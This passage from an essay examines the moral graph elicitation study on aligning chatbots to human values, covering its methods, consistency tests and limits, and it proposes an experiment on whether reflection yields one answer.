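Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried a different approach, *moral graph elicitation*, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They asked people to compare values directly. According to their earlier report on the trial, *OpenAI x DFT*, OpenAI funded it and they recruited 500 participants to represent the US population. They chose divisive topics, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone asking for advice about an abortion.

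A chatbot interviewed each participant about what they thought mattered in such a situation and summarised the answer on a "values card". Participants then read three generated stories in which someone moved from one card's value to another's, and answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person had become wiser. A value counts as wiser here if it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it with other concerns. The *moral graph* is a map of these votes, with arrows from each value to the ones that participants considered wiser.

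For the transplant list, one card might read "people should answer for their choices", and another "look at what each person was able to choose". In the story, someone who holds the first value comes to hold the second after meeting a patient who began drinking at 13. If most readers said that this person was wiser after the change, the graph would gain an arrow from the first card to the second.

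One test of success was whether the arrows were consistent. The graph had only one small *cycle*, a loop in which people consider B wiser than A, C wiser than B and A wiser than C. This is stronger evidence of consistency if people compared more of the pairs. Three values can't form a cycle if people compare only two of the three pairs, but if they compare all three and the arrows point at random, a cycle appears a quarter of the time.

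The stories could also have produced some of the consistency, because people who read a story about growth are more likely to see growth in it. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote the stories to suggest the kind of improvement they meant by "wiser", but acknowledge that participants may not have used the word that way. To test the stories' effect, half of the participants could read a reversed story, in which someone who used to ask what each patient was able to choose meets a drinker who ignored years of warnings, and comes to believe that people should answer for their choices. If readers called this person wiser too, the votes would depend more on the storytelling than on the values.

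The study also tested whether people accepted the process, and about 89% of participants felt that it had represented them well. That matters if the aim is to choose values for a chatbot that everyone uses. But it is little evidence of whether the graph shows what a particular speaker would come to value, because the arrows record other people's votes. The votes of people who began with the speaker's own value would be a better guide. If 80% of them considered the second card wiser, the speaker probably would too.

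Edelman, Lowe and others have since written a paper on "full-stack alignment". A forum post, *Full-Stack Alignment Paper / Idea from Edelman, Lowe et al*, praises their earlier method for eliciting values but expresses doubt that the new work will do much for AI alignment.

### Testing whether reflection has one result

Every method that predicts a person's reflective view has to deal with the spread of views that person could reach, and researchers could measure some of that spread now. They could recruit 200 people who put drinkers last and randomly divide them into two groups of 100. One group would see the survival figures and then talk to a patient with an addiction, and the other would do the same in reverse order. Everyone would then have a week to think before answering again.

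Suppose 70% of the group that sees the figures first drop the claim, compared with 50% of the group that meets the patient first. Leaving chance aside, at least 20% of these people would have reached a different view if they had done the same things in the other order. Even if a system correctly predicted both answers for such a person, it would still need a reason to call one of them what the person would value on reflection.
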